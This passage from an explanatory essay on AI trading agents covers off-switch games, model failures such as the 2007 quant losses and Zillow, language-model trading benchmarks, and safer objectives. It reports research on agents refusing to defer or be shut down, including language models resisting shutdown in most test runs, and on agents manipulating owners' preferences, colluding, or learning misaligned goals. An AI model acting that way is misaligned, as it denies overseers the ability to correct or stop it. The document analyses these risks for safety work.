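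This argument, known as the problem of fully updated deference, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which directed it at the Berkeley center where the off-switch game originated. If the agent has learned the owner's wishes correctly, its refusal to defer may do little harm. The refusal is dangerous if the agent was uncertain about the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI might let people correct it about the color, because it is uncertain about that, but it is certain that it should make paperclips.

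An agent can also have good reason not to defer when it knows things the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that writes code to delete a user's files. The computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only the user knows which. The code works properly on only one of them, and only the AI knows which. The four combinations of system and code are equally likely.

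| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the user's best policy is to agree only when the system is new, which is worth 1 on average. If the AI runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average is 1.75. So under the best policy the AI acts without asking half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and both have the same goal.

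Garber and colleagues also proved that if either side knows everything the other knows, letting that side make every decision loses nothing. An agent that completely understood both the market and its owner would therefore never need to consult the owner. The researchers found that giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often, so changing who knows what is not a simple way to preserve oversight.

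### Wishes that change

So far we have assumed that the owner's wishes are fixed. If they can change, the agent can't finish learning them. Suppose an owner who is happy to take risks today has a 5% chance of needing the money tomorrow. An agent that knew today's wishes exactly would still be only 95% sure of tomorrow's, and it would defer to the owner as long as the owner erred less than about 9.5% of the time. The agent therefore keeps some incentive to defer, provided that its model allows for the owner's wishes to change.

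But an agent may also be able to change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this at first, which counts as −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further showing at +100. If the system scores each day by what Bob wants that day, showing him the theories every day gives a positive total from the third day on.

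The trading agent has a similar option. Deferring to its owner is worth 6. If the agent could persuade the owner to enjoy risk, the trade would be worth 10 to the owner with those new preferences, so the agent would accept a loss of up to 4 to persuade the owner. The owner would still have a working off switch but would no longer want to use it. Persuasion would also remove the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the owner's wishes, so an agent told to eliminate uncertainty would have two reasons to try it.

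Judging everything by the owner's original wishes doesn't solve the problem. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his wishes, the system would try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

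Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose wishes count, including a person's final wishes and the wishes the person would have developed without the AI. Each one either could lead to unwanted influence or was too cautious to be useful. The most careful rule lets the AI act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the AI doing nothing, which rules out every action in Bob's case. They built these small examples to expose flaws, so the examples don't show how often the flaws matter. They remain cautiously optimistic because people usually manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

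### Putting the shutdown order first

Some other researchers make obeying a shutdown order part of the agent's objective instead of relying on its uncertainty about that objective. A finite penalty for disobeying isn't enough. If the penalty is 1,000 and the agent expects to earn 10 on each of the next 101 trades, it expects to come out 10 ahead by ignoring the order. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the order strict priority, so that no amount of success at other tasks can make up for disobeying it.

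*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) bases a similar design on an impossibility result. If an agent can permanently replace its own rewards with larger ones, no single reward function can make it accept correction in every environment in a broad class. The paper therefore uses several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task.

Strict priority could bring back endless checking, however. If no amount of profit can outweigh even a tiny chance of missing a shutdown order, the agent should spend the whole trading day testing its line to the supervisor. A designer could avoid this by having the agent ignore chances below some threshold, but would then have to choose the threshold.

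The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it is neutral between running for a shorter and a longer time. Such an agent wouldn't need to be uncertain about its objective.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical fixes for the shutdown problem make agents considerably worse at their tasks, and that the evidence may not justify that loss in performance. The most comprehensive test he found, by Schlatter and colleagues, gave 13 language models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown cut this rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

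Thorstad points out that no model in this test could do serious harm, and that most of the 13 showed little resistance. He also cites a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, in which three leading models stopped resisting once they were told exactly how to comply or that a more capable system would replace them. This fits the off-switch game fairly well, because a model given only its task has no evidence that stopping would help anyone, and an explanation provides some.

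### An incomplete objective for financial AI

Brunnermeier suggests applying the off-switch game to finance. Since the Basel II rules of 2004, banks have been able to use their own models, which supervisors vet, to calculate how much capital they need for credit risk. He proposes that supervisors vet banks' AI systems in a similar way and keep the systems' objectives explicitly incomplete. An AI would treat its stated reward, instructions and training examples as evidence about an unknown true objective, and would infer what the regulator and the central bank want from how they behave.

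Treating a rule as evidence of what its writers want could help when the rule is badly written. Banks often limit their value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed only rarely, say on 1% of days. A strategy with a 0.5% daily chance of losing everything can show no value at risk. An agent that treated the limit as everything regulators want would be free to use that strategy, while one that treated it as evidence would probably conclude that regulators don't want banks to fail.

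The objections above are harder to answer in finance than in a game with one owner. The agent and the person in the off-switch game have the same goal, but a bank wants profits that its regulator may want it to forgo. Regulators may also be unable to rank their own goals, such as low inflation and a stable banking system. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to an AI, because she may choose differently each time. An agent that mistook this inconsistency for error would become less willing to defer to her.

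Authorities' actions can also be a poor guide to what they want. Brunnermeier notes that central banks stepped in to help troubled markets in 2008, and again when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, because they can't credibly commit to stay out. An agent that inferred their wishes from this record might conclude that they like rescuing banks. If it learned their wishes correctly, it would have the knowledge that Brunnermeier fears AI traders will use to maneuver central banks into rescues.

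Brunnermeier argues that outsiders may be unable to verify what an AI is pursuing, so supervisors would also struggle to check that its objective was incomplete. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that an agent with an incomplete objective shuts down safely under conditions that include knowing everything the human overseer observes. That condition would fail for a bank's AI, which wouldn't see the confidential reports its supervisor receives from other banks. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), Carey says safe shutdown requires an obedient and cautious agent and a vigilant overseer. Brunnermeier doubts that people can be vigilant about trades they don't understand. He expects them to approve blindly, and an agent gains nothing by deferring to someone who approves blindly.

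He also warns that an off switch for AI trading may be an illusion, because suddenly stopping the systems that supply most of a market's liquidity could cause chaos. In the off-switch game, switching off is worth 0. If it were worth −30, a rational supervisor would allow even the trade worth −20, and deferring to the supervisor would be worth −2, the same as acting at once.

Brunnermeier's main structural proposal, to keep a separate venue where people trade without AI, could help because essential trading could move there if the AI systems stopped. If that reduced the cost of switching off from 30 to 5, a supervisor would stop the −20 trade, and deferring would be worth 4 to the agent. The supervisor would still have to recognize the bad trade when the agent proposed it.

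## What has happened when market systems met conditions their models left out?

Trading systems have lost large sums when markets did something their models left out, but borrowed money, haste or human decisions usually made the losses worse. Two well-documented cases are the losses of quantitative hedge funds in August 2007 and the failure of Zillow's home-buying business in 2021. More recently, researchers have tested AI traders in live markets and in simulated ones, where the causes of a failure are easier to separate.

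### The quantitative funds in August 2007

A market-neutral fund buys some stocks and bets against others of equal total value, so a rise or fall in the whole market should hardly affect it. In the week of August 6, 2007, several funds that used quantitative models to run such portfolios reported the worst losses in their history. Some of the most consistently profitable had lost 5% to 30% so far that month. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

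The funds keep their strategies secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. It makes money when some of those moves reverse. The table compares its returns without borrowing to those of the S&P 500.

| Date | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 |
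|---|---|---|
| Monday, August 6 | +0.50% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The strategy lost 6.85% in three days, although the market rose on two of them. Its daily returns in 2006 had a standard deviation of 0.52%, which makes the loss about 7.6 standard deviations for a three-day period. A risk model that assumed returns followed a bell curve and were independent from day to day would give a loss that large a probability of about one in 70 trillion in any given three days, a surprisal of about 46 bits.

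Khandani and Lo argue that at least one large fund with a similar portfolio sold it quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Its sales pushed down the prices of stocks that similar funds owned, and closing its bets against other stocks pushed those prices up. The similar funds lost money on both sides and cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same directions. When the selling stopped, prices recovered, but the funds that had sold missed part of the recovery.

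Any popular strategy, even a senseless one, could lose money this way. Khandani and Lo imagine many funds buying every stock with an odd identification number and betting against every stock with an even one. If one large fund closes its positions quickly, all the others lose money.

The models were incomplete in two ways. They omitted mortgage losses, which a model of stock prices had no reason to include. The funds also reacted to each other, so each fund's risk depended on how many others held the same stocks and how quickly they would sell. Khandani and Lo suggest that quantitative models may have failed because they didn't capture this. In later work, they quote an analyst, Rothman, who complained that risk models had not allowed for quantitative managers "becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion".

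Forced selling was a known risk, since it had nearly destroyed the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. But Khandani and Lo found that the turmoil of August 1998 had little or no effect on their simulated strategy, so a model fitted to the strategy's own record would not have captured that risk.

Leverage (investing borrowed money) is the main competing explanation. The simulated strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 and only 0.13% a day in 2007, before trading costs. Khandani and Lo attribute this decline partly to competition and better trading technology, so the market had been changing for years. To match the 1998 return in 2007, a fund would have needed about 4.4 times as much exposure. At that level, the three-day loss would have been about 30% of its capital, and its lenders might well have demanded that it sell. A fund with the same model but no borrowing could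 have kept its positions and lost 0.43% over the week.

The model's omission therefore cost a patient fund little but was disastrous for a heavily indebted one. It would also have been hard to detect from past results. Khandani and Lo compare such strategies to a gamble with a 98% chance of winning $100,000 and a 2% chance of losing $1 million. The gamble is worth $78,000 on average, but an examiner who watched 34 rounds would have about an even chance of seeing no losses.

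Khandani and Lo (2008), in a second paper titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, used records of individual trades to trace the selling. They found signs that funds had been unwinding similar portfolios since July, and that the main wave began on the morning of Monday, August 6. They also found that market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell at any time, began withdrawing money on August 8, just when the funds most needed someone to trade with. Liquidity depended on other firms' willingness to take risks, though the funds had treated it as a feature of the market.

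### Zillow's home-buying algorithm

Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes in 2018, planning to make minor repairs and resell them. On a November 2021 earnings call, Zillow (2021) explained that the plan had depended on forecasting home prices three to six months ahead. The company had tested its forecasts on historical data and told investors that it would stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on the homes it sold.

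Prices then moved in ways Zillow had not allowed for in its models. The pandemic briefly froze the housing market, and afterwards prices rose faster than ever before. In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made 5.76% on its homes, nearly three times the upper limit of its target. For the fourth quarter, it expected to lose 5% to 7%.

Zillow lost a lot of money on houses it owned during a boom. *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles* (Carlson, 2021) reports that American home prices rose by nearly 20% in the year to August 2021, the most in the history of the index it cites. But a buyer who expects a boom to continue can lose money when it slows. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 and prices have been rising by 1.5% a month, which is about 20% a year. A forecaster who extends that trend expects the house to sell for $437,000 in six months. If prices rise by only 0.5%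 a month instead, it will sell for $412,000, about 6% less than the forecast.

Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. On November 2, Zillow (2021) cut the value of its stock of homes by $304 million because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It also announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. For the full year, Zillow reported a pre-tax loss of $881 million on its homes division. Zillow (2023) told its shareholders that it owned 10,000 homes at the start of 2022 and had sold them all by the end of the year.

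Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the company could have blamed rare events, adjusted its models and carried on, but he thought it naive to assume such events wouldn't happen again. When Zillow included the larger forecasting errors in its business plan, it found a high likelihood that the business would eventually endanger the whole company. Zillow was still small in this business and needed to grow to become consistently profitable, but growth would have made each error more expensive. It stopped while it could still recover, which the always-exploring agents in an earlier section would not have done.

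The rate of home price growth drifted during the pandemic, and sellers' reactions to Zillow's offers may also have mattered. Suppose an algorithm's offers are 5% too high half the time and 5% too low the other half. If owners, who know their own homes well, accept only the high offers, the company will overpay by 5% on every home it buys, even though its average offer is right. About 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it, so this kind of selection could have been large.

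The investors suing Zillow give a different explanation, summarized in an order from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc., et al* (2022). They allege that in early 2021 Zillow's model underestimated how fast prices were rising, so the company's offers were too low and it missed its purchase targets. It wanted to reach 5,000 homes a month and was behind its rivals. They say managers then started "Project Ketchup", which raised offers by an average of 4% to 8% above what the algorithm and pricing analysts recommended. Because Zillow was overpaying, it cut its renovation budgets, contractors began to refuse jobs, and unsold homes piled up. A later order from the same court, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), describes increases of as much as 7%.

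If the allegations are true, the markups alone could explain all of the expected 5% to 7% loss, even if every forecast had been perfect. A slowing boom could explain it too. The public record doesn't show how much each contributed, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Law360 lists a September 2027 trial date for *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. Zillow argues that it revealed the manual markups only in mid-November 2021, after the period the suit covers, according to an appeals court ruling attached to its Supreme Court petition (Zillow, 2026). This argument suggests that both sides accept that the markups existed.

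Better forecasts or wider margins for error would have helped if the problem was a slowing boom, but not if managers were overriding the algorithm to meet a growth target.

### Language models that trade

Researchers have also tested trading agents built on large language models. Prices from the period covered by a model's training data make a poor test, because that data may include accounts of what happened. An agent that appears to predict the 2020 crash may be reproducing what was in its training data. Tests therefore need to use prices from after the training data ends.

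*StockBench* (2025) tested AI models on stock trading over a four-month period. Buying the stocks at the start and holding them would have returned 0.4%, with a fall of 15.2% from peak to trough along the way. Most of the models beat that return, and several earned more than 2%. All of them had smaller falls, and the best limited theirs to between about 11% and 14%. Models trained to reason at length did no better overall than ordinary ones.

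Holding cash could explain part of these good results. An investor who kept between 10% and 26% of the money in cash would also have had falls of about 11% to 14%. Holding cash cost almost nothing in a period when stocks returned 0.4%, though it would have been expensive in a boom. It doesn't explain the returns above 2%, but luck might. Suppose chance alone typically makes an agent's four-month return differ from the benchmark's by 6 percentage points. An agent whose skill was worth 1.6 points every four months would have to trade for nearly 19 years before its average lead was twice the standard error, and few markets keep the same rules for that long.

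*When Agents Trade* (2025) tested AI agents in real time on stocks and cryptocurrencies. They often did better than buying and holding, and DeepFundAgent was the most consistent. HedgeFundAgent, in which sixteen specialized agents report to two managing agents, gained 39.66% on the cryptocurrency ether in one setup but lost money on bitcoin. TradeAgent gained 21.91% on Tesla shares when it ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and lost 38.72% when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a difference of about 60 percentage points from changing only the language model. No agent or model was consistently best across all the assets.

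In a 50-day live test, *LiveTradeBench* (2025) compared agents in the stock market and in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Agents that did well in one market did not reliably do well in the other. High scores on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, did not reliably lead to better trading either.

The models in these tests are now more than a year old, so the returns are a poor guide to what current ones could earn. The tests are also short, which newer models won't fix. In the invented two-regime market, where regimes last 20 days on average, a 50-day test has an 8% chance of falling within a single regime. Some real regimes last for decades, and a 50-day test during one of them will almost never include a change. The tests also used small or simulated orders, so they can't show how other traders would respond to a large agent, and those responses were the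 main problem in 2007.

### Decades of falling interest rates

Brunnermeier imagines developers training a trading system to earn the best return for the risk it takes, using data from several decades in which interest rates mostly fell. Long-term bonds gain the most when rates fall, so holding them would have been a good policy throughout training. The system may learn only to hold long-term bonds.

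A bond that pays $1,000 in 20 years is worth about $377 when the interest rate is 5%. If the rate falls to 4%, the bond's value rises by 21%. If the rate rises to 6%, the value falls by 17%. A system that always held such bonds would look skillful until rates began to rise, and would then lose money for as long as they kept rising.

Brunnermeier uses this example to illustrate inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues a goal that differs from the one its developers trained it on. The developers' objective was sensible, and the system scored well on it. But the goals "hold long-term bonds" and "earn the best return for the risk" led to the same trades in all the training data, so nothing in training favored the goal the developers wanted, and more data from the same decades would not have helped.

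Better forecasts would have reduced Zillow's losses, but a system that has learned to hold long-term bonds might forecast the rise in rates correctly and hold them anyway. An examiner who checked only its forecasts would miss the problem. To find it, the examiner would have to test the system's trades under rising rates, using older data or a simulation.

The example is hypothetical, and it has a more ordinary possible explanation. A system could hold long-term bonds because it wrongly expected rates to keep falling, and the losses would look the same from the outside.

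### Simulated markets of learning agents

Researchers can use simulations to isolate the effects of agents on each other because they know each agent's exact objective. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) simulated a market where several traders know what an asset is worth. Other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price without knowing who placed which order. Each informed trader is a simple Q-learning program that learns from its own profits. The programs can't communicate and aren't told to cooperate.

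The informed trading programs learned to trade less than their information justified. If they had competed, they would have traded heavily on what they knew, which would have pushed the price toward the asset's true value and used up most of their profit. By holding back, they earned more than competition would allow, while prices became less informative and the market less liquid. Dou and colleagues found two ways the programs came to hold back.

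The first works like a cartel. When random trading is light and prices are not already efficient, each program can detect from the price whether others are trading heavily. If the price moves too far from its usual level, they all trade aggressively, which lowers everyone's profits. This threat keeps each program from trading heavily.

The second route, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", comes from bad luck that leaves the programs with low estimates they never correct. Suppose a bold trade earns either 11 or −9, with equal probability, depending on what the random traders do. It is worth 1 on average, while a cautious trade always earns 0.5. Half the programs that try the bold trade will lose 9 the first time and avoid it from then on. The other half will gain 11, try it again and learn more about its true value. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates,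 and the programs become too cautious on average.

A program in this state may have accurate beliefs about everything it still does and false beliefs only about trades it no longer makes, so ordinary trading would never reveal the error. An objective that rewarded a program for predicting its own results would give a full score to one that had stopped trying anything new.

In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) trained neural networks as trading agents, each of which learned to divide its money between a riskless asset and one of ten American stocks. They estimated from real data how other investors' demand would respond to prices. To rule out collusion, they let the agents see only information that didn't depend on past trades. They then compared the agents with ideal traders who knew exactly how prices were formed, including the effect of their own orders.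 Apart from random shocks, those ideal traders had the complete model that an objective assuming complete knowledge requires.

The learning agents came fairly close to the ideal traders. Both bought more when public signals pointed to higher returns and traded less aggressively when their own orders were large enough to move the price. The learning agents also made prices more efficient and the market more liquid.

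The agents did worse when there were many of them or when they controlled more money. To learn, each agent has to try random trades, which move the price. The other agents see only the price and can't tell which part of a change came from someone else's experiment. Gufler and colleagues call this a learning externality. If each agent's experiments add the same variance to the price, an agent learning alongside nine others faces nine times as much of this variance as an agent learning alongside one. With no other noise, it would need about nine times as many trades to measure the same effect.

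As a result, the agents didn't reduce their positions enough as they grew larger, and increased them too much when they had more competitors. Their profits fell below those of the ideal traders, and prices stayed easier to predict from public information. The problem wouldn't appear in a test with only one agent, so a developer who tested a trading agent alone on historical data could overestimate how well it would do in a market full of similar agents.

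The agents were too cautious in one study and too aggressive in the other when they had many competitors. Dou and colleagues gave their agents private information, while the agents in the other study used public signals. Gufler and colleagues also point out that simple Q-learning has to sort prices and trades into a limited number of categories, which can distort what an agent learns. Both studies nevertheless found that prices were less efficient than they would have been with fully informed, competing traders, whereas Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that cheap analysis should make prices more informative.

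In these simulations, closure failed only because the agents affected each other, without leverage, haste or any outside event. But the agents are far simpler than real trading firms, and Dou and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. We cannot tell from either simulation how large the effect is on a real exchange.

### Few firms say what their systems are for

Nobody outside the funds that lost money in 2007 knows what objectives their models had. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds or their lenders, and warned readers to be skeptical of their conclusions. In 2007, they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. A year later, they believed that even those directly involved may not have been fully aware of the wider situation. Each fund knew its own positions, but its losses came from the positions other funds held.

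The historical cases are also a biased sample, since researchers and courts rarely investigate a model that left something out and made money anyway. They can show how a missing condition leads to losses, but not how often. There is no public evidence that anyone told these systems to understand a market completely. The funds and Zillow presumably wanted profits, so their failures are evidence about models that treat a market as closed, and only indirectly about objectives that require models to do so.

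Zillow is unusual because it published a target, which was to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even. This narrow goal doesn't require a complete understanding of the housing market. When the company missed it in both directions within a year, investors could see the failure in its quarterly results, and its managers had a measurable reason to stop.

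## Which objectives can be specified instead?

Designers can replace "understand the market completely" with several narrower objectives. Each one still assumes something about the world, but the assumption is written down, so people can judge it before the agent starts and sometimes notice when it turns out to be false.

### A bounded question with an expiry date

Brunnermeier's definition already gives a question a scope and a tolerance. In a market whose rules drift, it also needs an expiry date.

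Suppose a fund asks what share of days the two-regime market spends in turbulence in the long run, to within 5 percentage points, under the exchange's present rules. The answer today is 50%. Suppose also that the nightly chance of a calm market turning turbulent, now 5%, can drift by up to 0.2 percentage points a month, while the chance of turbulence ending stays at 5%. The answer would be off by more than 5 points if the first chance fell below about 4.1% or rose above about 6.1%. Drifting to the nearer limit, 4.1%, would take at least four and a half months, so the answer should expire after four.

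Whoever sets that date needs a limit on how fast the rules can drift, which past drift can suggest but not prove. The agent must also notice when a change takes the market outside the question's scope. That is easy if the exchange announces a new margin requirement, but hard if funds start borrowing more without announcing it.

### Low regret against a named comparator

Even when we can't guarantee that an agent will be accurate in every regime, we can guarantee that it won't fall far behind a particular benchmark. In 1991, Thomas Cover proposed a trading method called the Universal Portfolio, whose benchmark is the best fixed mix of assets in hindsight, rebalanced daily to the same proportions. The method in effect divides its money among all possible mixes and leaves each share invested. Its regret is the logarithm of the ratio of the benchmark's final wealth to its own.

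This guarantee holds for any sequence of prices, but it is weak. For three assets, *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) cites a proof by Cover and Ordentlich that after n days a version of the method has at least 1/(2n + 1) of the rival's wealth. After a trading year, that is 1/501. Over 40 years, the guaranteed growth rate is about 25 percentage points a year below the rival's, and the gap would take more than 1,300 years to shrink to one point. Real markets are rarely as bad as this worst case, but *Beating the Best Constant Rebalancing Portfolio in Long-Term Investment* (2025) points out that the method always trails the best fixed mix, and by more in practice than people had hoped.

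A fixed mix is also a poor rival in a changing market. *Universal Dynamic Portfolios* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the rival change its mix over time. It proves that the worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(dTP), where d is the number of assets, T the number of days and P the total movement in the rival's mix, until it reaches its maximum, which is proportional to T. If the rival keeps moving at a steady rate, the worst-case average daily shortfall therefore never shrinks to zero, as with the bandit agent. If the rival switches only S times, the paper's method keeps the regret to about d(1 + S) log(dT), up to a constant. A designer can therefore ask an agent to keep up with a rival that switches three times a year, but not with one that switches every day. Rumi and Cesa-Bianchi note that a rival that can change arbitrarily each round could have no losses at all, even when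 the outcomes are completely unpredictable.

Trading costs add a further limit, because an agent that knows the best position may not be able to afford to move there. In *When Is Tracking Affordable?*, Patel (2026) gave an agent a fixed budget for movement and told it the rival's whole path in advance. Suppose the best position switches between all stock and all cash 12 times a year, at regular intervals, and the agent's budget covers six moves. If it follows the first six switches and then stays put, it is in the wrong position for about a quarter of the year. For a similar case, Patel computed the best possible plan, which was wrong 24.2% of the time, compared with 25% for the simple plan. On five real series, including the S&P 500, oil and Bitcoin, regret stayed high until the budget was about as large as the rival's total movement.

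An agent can also have low regret and still lose heavily. If every mix of the named assets loses 40%, an agent that matches the best mix loses 40% too.

### Calibrated forecasts and permission to abstain

An agent can give a range instead of a single number, and the designer can require the range to contain the outcome 90% of the time. Conformal prediction turns any forecasting model into one that gives ranges. In its simplest form, it finds the margin that covered 90% of the model's past errors and extends the next forecast by that margin in both directions. The 90% guarantee requires past and future errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, and drift breaks this condition.

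Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version for changing data in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), and tested it on stock market volatility. The method adjusts the error rate it aims for after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − Zₜ),

where α is the target miss rate, Zₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next interval. Each hit raises it by 0.1 points.

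Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, gives a bound on the share of misses after τ days:

share of misses ≤ α + (α + γ)/(γτ).

In this example the bound is 14.4% after 250 days and 11.1% after 1,000, and it holds however the market changes. But it applies only to the average, so in a sudden crisis the intervals could miss on 12 days in a row before the working rate falls below zero and the method gives an infinite interval. An agent could also reach exactly 90% coverage by giving an infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) makes the general point that good long-run coverage doesn't rule out useless intervals or ensure reliable ones at any particular time.

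Fang proved that no method can do better on every day without assumptions about the shifts. The agent has to commit to its interval before it sees the outcome. For any finite interval, some possible world looks the same until that day and then produces an outcome far outside it. The only interval that is safe every day is the infinite one, which amounts to abstaining.

Fang's own method therefore limits the average chance of a miss. It gives a finite interval only when the average would stay within the limit even if that day's interval were certain to miss. At a 10% target, any method with this guarantee almost always has to abstain for at least the first nine days, because a certain miss on any of them would push the average above 10%. The guarantee can cover a recent window instead of the whole record, but if the window has a fixed length, the method stays extra conservative however long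 it runs.

Enforcing the average miss rate too strictly makes prediction intervals worse in quiet markets. An ideal forecaster with exactly a 10% chance of missing each day would have about 100 misses in 1,000 days, give or take nine or ten. A method that must stay closer to 100 than this has to widen or narrow its intervals just to bring its count of misses back toward 100. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, proved that the requirement does not make intervals significantly worse if the permitted gap from the target rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of days. Stricter requirements make the intervals worse on stable data.

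Choosing γ, the speed of adjustment, in the 2021 method requires knowing how fast the world is changing. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) removes this requirement by tuning γ as data arrive, and bounds the method's regret over every time interval of a given length.

A designer who lets an agent abstain has to penalize abstention, because an agent scored only on its wrong forecasts will always abstain. The size of the penalty then determines how often the agent forecasts when it shouldn't.

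### The worst case over a stated set of models

A cautious designer can list several models of the market and tell the agent to choose the action a whose worst result across them is best:

maxₐ min_{p ∈ C} E_p[u(a)].

An agent can be told to choose the action with the highest worst-case expected value across a set of models. Suppose the market is calm, and a trade earns $10,000 if it stays calm overnight but loses $60,000 if it doesn't. If the models put the chance of the calm ending between 5% and 10%, the trade's worst expected value is a gain of $3,000, so the agent trades. If the set also includes models with chances up to 20%, the worst is a loss of $4,000, so the agent declines. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the agent's added caution comes entirely from the designer's choice of models.

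Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguishes ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which model in the set is right, from misspecification, which is the possibility that none of them is. A true chance of 30% would be misspecification here, and the formula doesn't protect against it. Mixing the listed models doesn't help either, because the worst mixture is always one of those models (*Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, 2026).

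Making the set very large also has a drawback. In *Robust Optimal Portfolio in a Mixture Setting with Partial Ambiguity* (2026), the best portfolio approaches an equal split among all the assets as the set grows without limit. In that limit, the agent's information about the assets has no effect on its choice.

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought robust control into economics, build the set of models around a single approximating model and consider statistical disturbances to it. The designer then needs only one model and a measure of how much to doubt it, but the form of the doubt affects which policy is recommended. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) describes how one classic treatment of uncertainty implies that a central bank should respond less strongly than it otherwise would, while robust control has often implied a stronger response.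 Brunnermeier adds that robust control can't be applied directly to an AI trader if nobody can specify the range of its behavior.

Incomplete models help somewhat. A model could state only that the nightly chance lies between 5% and 20%, without describing how it moves. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies agents that learn which such models are consistent with their environment. An agent with low regret against all the consistent models earns an average reward at least about as high as the best worst-case guarantee any of them offers. At least one model must still be correct about what it does state. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first working agent on similar principles, which had lower worst-case regret than standard learners. They tested it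 only on small problems in which nothing carries over from one decision to the next.

### An alarm for drift

If the agent's model may stop working, someone can monitor it and take over when it does. One way to monitor it is to imagine a gambler who bets each day that the agent's 90% interval will miss. The gambler's money triples after a miss and shrinks to seven ninths after a hit. This bet is fair if the chance of a miss is 10%, so a large gain is evidence that something has changed. Nobody knows when a change will come, so the gambler starts again with $1 whenever the total falls below that. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold.

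The table gives approximate delays for two kinds of change. If price moves follow a bell curve and triple in size, the miss rate rises to about 60%.

| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm in 60 days | Delay if misses rise to 30% | Delay if misses rise to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | at most 60% | 30 days | 8 days |
| $250 | at most 24% | 36 days | 10 days |
| $1,000 | at most 6% | 45 days | 12 days |

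Raising the threshold tenfold cuts the bound on false alarms tenfold but delays the slower detection by only about 15 days. Detection could still be too slow for a heavily indebted fund in a week like that of August 2007.

The bet in the table works best against a miss rate of 30%. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* avoids choosing a bet and a starting date in advance by combining many of each. But thirty days after a change, the combined bet could have as little as 1/61 of the money that the best single bet would have, and not knowing the date of the change can reduce this further.

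Adaptive intervals widen until the miss rate returns to 10%, which can hide the drift that the alarm is meant to catch. The gambler should therefore bet against intervals from the unadjusted model.

Halting a market or an agent after an alarm can create new risks. Brunnermeier warns that AI traders could exploit a rule for halting the market, for example by triggering a halt to freeze out rivals or by positioning themselves for the reopening. Switching an agent off abruptly can also leave its hedges half finished. The person who takes over therefore needs to know what the agent holds and, like the mentor in an earlier section, be competent in the new regime.

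### Asking for enough

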